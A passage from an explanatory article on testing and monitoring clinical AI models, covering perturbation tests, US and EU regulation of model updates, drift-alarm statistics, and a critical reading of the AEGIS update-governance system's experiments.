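Passing the test is weaker evidence if developers trained the model on the same perturbations, as Horst and colleagues did with their bone-age model. This training will probably help the model cope with the real detector if the simulated one resembles it. But if the simulation is wrong, the model may have learned to handle only the simulation, and a test that uses the same simulation won't reveal this. The hospital can ask the supplier which perturbations it used in training and add a test of a different kind.

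The perturbation may also have been too mild. To find out, the tester can increase its strength until the model fails. If the model fails just above the strength first tested, the safety margin is thin. If the model's output doesn't change even at an extreme strength, the test may be faulty. For instance, software that evens out the brightness of every image will undo a brightness perturbation before it reaches the model.

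A test result applies only to the changes the tester included. The hospital tested only changes in noise, edges and tone. In March, the new detector may also label its images differently, so that the router stops forwarding them, or radiographers may position patients differently at the new equipment. Concluding from a passed test that a model is robust therefore depends on the coverage premise, that the test included the changes that matter. When this premise is false, the main protection is monitoring after the change.

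A failure can be misleading if the perturbation has hidden the disease. Suppose the simulated X-rays of the nine patients lying down who lost their alerts are mixed with other X-rays, and radiologists cannot see a pneumothorax in seven of the nine. The model then did no worse than the radiologists on those seven, though the patients still have a pneumothorax. If the simulation is too strong, the tester should reduce the severity and repeat the test. If it is accurate, the new detector will hide the disease from radiologists as well as the model, and the hospital should change the detector's settings before considering changes to the model.

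The kidney experiment has a similar complication. The tests that D'Amour and colleagues removed carry real information about a patient's health, and kidney function varies somewhat over the day, so some loss of accuracy was reasonable. The differences between copies of the same network are better evidence of a problem, because all the copies lost the same information.

A test input may also be one that the live model could never receive, such as a creatinine value in the wrong unit that a range check would have stopped. Before counting a failure, the tester should be able to name the machine, person or program that could produce the input.

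### What official bodies ask for

US and EU rules expect manufacturers to keep medical AI working after its release, but largely let them choose the tests and limits. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found plans for post-deployment monitoring in only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

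The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, funds research on this problem through its *PRECISE-AI* programme. According to the programme page, no clinical AI model receives regular testing during use, and hospitals rely mainly on doctors' intuition to notice when one gets worse. The programme aims to build tools that automatically establish the correct answer for each patient, monitor the model, find the cause of any decline and correct it. Other teams will work on communicating uncertainty, share data between institutions and verify the results independently. The programme places no duties on hospitals. It also aims for corrections to work without human oversight, which seems risky unless each correction first passes the tests required of any other update.

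The FDA's August 2025 guidance on planned changes applies more directly to updates. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) explains that manufacturers generally lock a model once it is authorised. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can describe future modifications in advance, including how it will make and check them and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes within it need no new submission. The guidance is not legally binding, and it covers changes to the product, so it does not give a hospital a ready-made test to use when it replaces its own scanner. The FDA's guidelines on software as a medical device also emphasise monitoring performance in real use, as Dolin and colleagues note. The FDA's adverse event database is a poor substitute for this monitoring, because a gradual loss of accuracy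 is not a reportable event.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both aims of perturbation testing. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and protected against deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples. Manufacturers must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use, but the article sets no numerical minimum.

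These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law regulates, such as medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

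Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented in advance do not need a new conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before sale. Afdideh and colleagues say it is still unclear which changes count as substantial, and that the EU has no full equivalent of the American plan. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* argues that both systems have advantages, since the American one permits quick corrections when a model drifts and the European one makes responsibility easier to trace.

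### Testing the alarms

Testers can also use perturbations to test monitoring software. The tester replays a year of stored data in its original order and introduces a change from a chosen day onwards, such as removing a tenth of all blood results. The number of days until the alarm goes off is the *detection delay*. Replaying the unaltered year gives the number of false alarms. A more sensitive alarm has a shorter delay but more false alarms. If each model's daily check has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a hospital with 20 models will have about 73 false alarms a year to investigate, and staff may start to ignore them.

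Guan and colleagues distinguish data monitoring from model monitoring. Data monitoring compares recent inputs with earlier ones and needs no diagnoses. Model monitoring compares performance when diagnoses are available, and otherwise compares the distribution of outputs.

Inputs can change without the model performing worse. If a hospital opens a sports clinic, its X-ray patients will become younger and an alarm on inputs may go off, even though the model may be more accurate for young people. Performance can also drop without an input alarm going off. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven kidney-injury models over nine years in which the ranking of patients stayed stable while the predicted risks drifted away from the real ones. One cause was a change in the relation between findings and outcomes, which an alarm on inputs alone may miss.

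Dolin and colleagues therefore argue for two separate statistical tests. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of patient data before and after deployment, M₀ and M₁ the model's performance on them, and τ the largest acceptable loss. The starting assumptions, which the data may overturn, are:

- for a shift in the data: p₀ = p₁
- for a loss of performance: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

Unlike a rule of thumb, such a test has a known false-alarm rate if its assumptions hold. However, the performance test needs diagnoses. A hospital needs about 340 confirmed cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85 to 80 per cent. At 20 cases a month, collecting them takes 17 months, whereas a shift in inputs may be detectable within days.

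Dolin and colleagues suggest testing performance once a shift has been detected. This reduces the number of confirmed diagnoses needed, but a hospital that looks only for shifts in inputs will miss cases in which the relationship between inputs and diagnoses changes while the inputs themselves do not. Their separate test for that kind of drift also needs diagnoses, so it seems wise to keep confirming them for a small random sample of patients. The performance test also assumes that the loss is acceptable unless there is strong evidence otherwise, so with few cases it will rarely raise an alarm. That may be tolerable for monitoring, but a hospital approving a planned change should assume that the loss is unacceptable until there is strong evidence that it is acceptable, as in the detector example.

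### AEGIS and its injected drift

AEGIS is a set of rules and software for updating a model repeatedly. At each update, it evaluates the new model on a fixed test set that developers never use for training. Separately, it checks whether the model already in use is still safe on the latest patients. Afdideh and colleagues set out the rules in a preprint in March 2026:

| Output | Main condition |
|---|---|
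| Reject | The new model's performance is below a safety floor |
| Clinical review | It is barely above the floor, or has fallen too far below a fixed reference |
| Conditional approval | The inputs have drifted slightly, or a score for qualities such as fairness is low |
| Approve | The new model passes every check |
| Alarm | The model in use performs poorly on new data, or the inputs have drifted greatly |

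The fixed reference prevents small losses from adding up. If every version could be 0.015 worse than its predecessor, ten updates could cost 0.15.

The researchers tested the system with a random forest that detects sepsis, using public intensive-care records from two hospitals. The fixed test set had 4,067 patients. The minimum sensitivity was 0.65, and the largest allowed fall from the reference sensitivity of 0.723 was 0.015. Updates 1 to 5 used ordinary data from the first hospital, and all were approved. The researchers then deliberately introduced problems.

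| Update | What they changed | Drift score | New model's sensitivity | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | New patients came from the second hospital | 0.412 | 0.809 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | The second hospital's records entered the training data | 0.000 | 0.702 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records had extreme values | 1.000 | 0.697 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Nothing (clean data) | 0.029 | 0.824 | Approve |
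| 10 | 25,000 records had corrupted values and labels | 1.000 | 0.428 | Reject, with alarm |

ROC-AUC was still 0.912 at update 10, when the model missed more than half of the sepsis cases, so a monitor that tracked only ROC-AUC would have given little cause for concern. But the researchers designed each problem to produce a particular output, and they say the test checks the logic of the rules and does not measure how well the system detects unplanned drift.

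At update 8, the new model was approved even though its sensitivity was lower than the 0.702 that had sent the previous one to clinical review. According to the paper, the comparison with the reference would have sent this model to review too, but the complete system applies what the paper calls "gold-standard deferral" when the alarm goes off. A hospital should be wary of a rule under which an alarm about the old model makes it easier to approve a worse new one.

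The allowed fall in sensitivity of 0.015 also looks small. Retraining on more data from the same hospital had already moved sensitivity between 0.723 and 0.753, a range twice as wide. Ordinary variation between training runs would therefore trigger some reviews.

The drift score is based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40 per cent of earlier patients and 55 per cent of new ones have a temperature below 37 degrees, the largest gap is at least 0.15. The system tests 34 features and uses a stricter significance level because it runs so many tests. The score appears to be the share of features that differ significantly, since 0.412 is 14/34 and 0.029 is 1/34. If so, at least 11 features must differ significantly to reach the 0.30 threshold for slight drift. A creatinine feed in the wrong unit would affect only one or a few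 features, so the score would probably not reveal it.

Afdideh and colleagues also tested the score on real differences between the hospitals, without injecting anything. For each batch size, they drew 100 batches of patients from each hospital and compared them with other patients from the first hospital.

| Patients per batch | Mean score, same hospital | Mean score, other hospital | Other hospital detected at 0.30 |
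|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.538 | 100% |

The score rises with batch size because a larger batch makes smaller gaps significant. With 34 tests, an overall error rate of 5 per cent and a much larger comparison group, a gap in a batch of n patients must exceed about 1.9/√n to be significant. This threshold is about 0.38 for 25 patients and 0.085 for 500.

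At 100 patients, the score already separated the two hospitals perfectly, but it never reached 0.30. A threshold suited to that batch size would have detected the difference much sooner. In an intensive-care unit with 10 admissions a day, waiting for 500 patients instead of 100 takes 50 days instead of 10.

None of the 100 batches produced a false alarm, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. The batches were also random samples from one hospital's data, so they did not differ by season as batches from successive months would.

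The second demonstration used brain scans from 2,601 people, including patients scanned before surgery and after treatment, so the shift was real. Here the alarm went off whenever the new model's average score for outlining the tumour on the latest batch was lower than the previous model's average on the batch before. It went off three times, for falls of 0.003, 0.023 and 0.010. Given roughly 200 patients per batch and the reported variation between patients, each fall was smaller than its standard error, so all three alarms could easily be due to chance.

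The last five updates in this demonstration were rejected because the new models did worse on the fixed test set than the model already released, which had scored 0.742. Yet the new models scored high on incoming patients, reaching 0.931 at update 11. The later batches may have been easier, or the fixed test set may no longer have resembled the patients the hospital was treating. Running the released model and the new one on the same recent batch would help distinguish these explanations.
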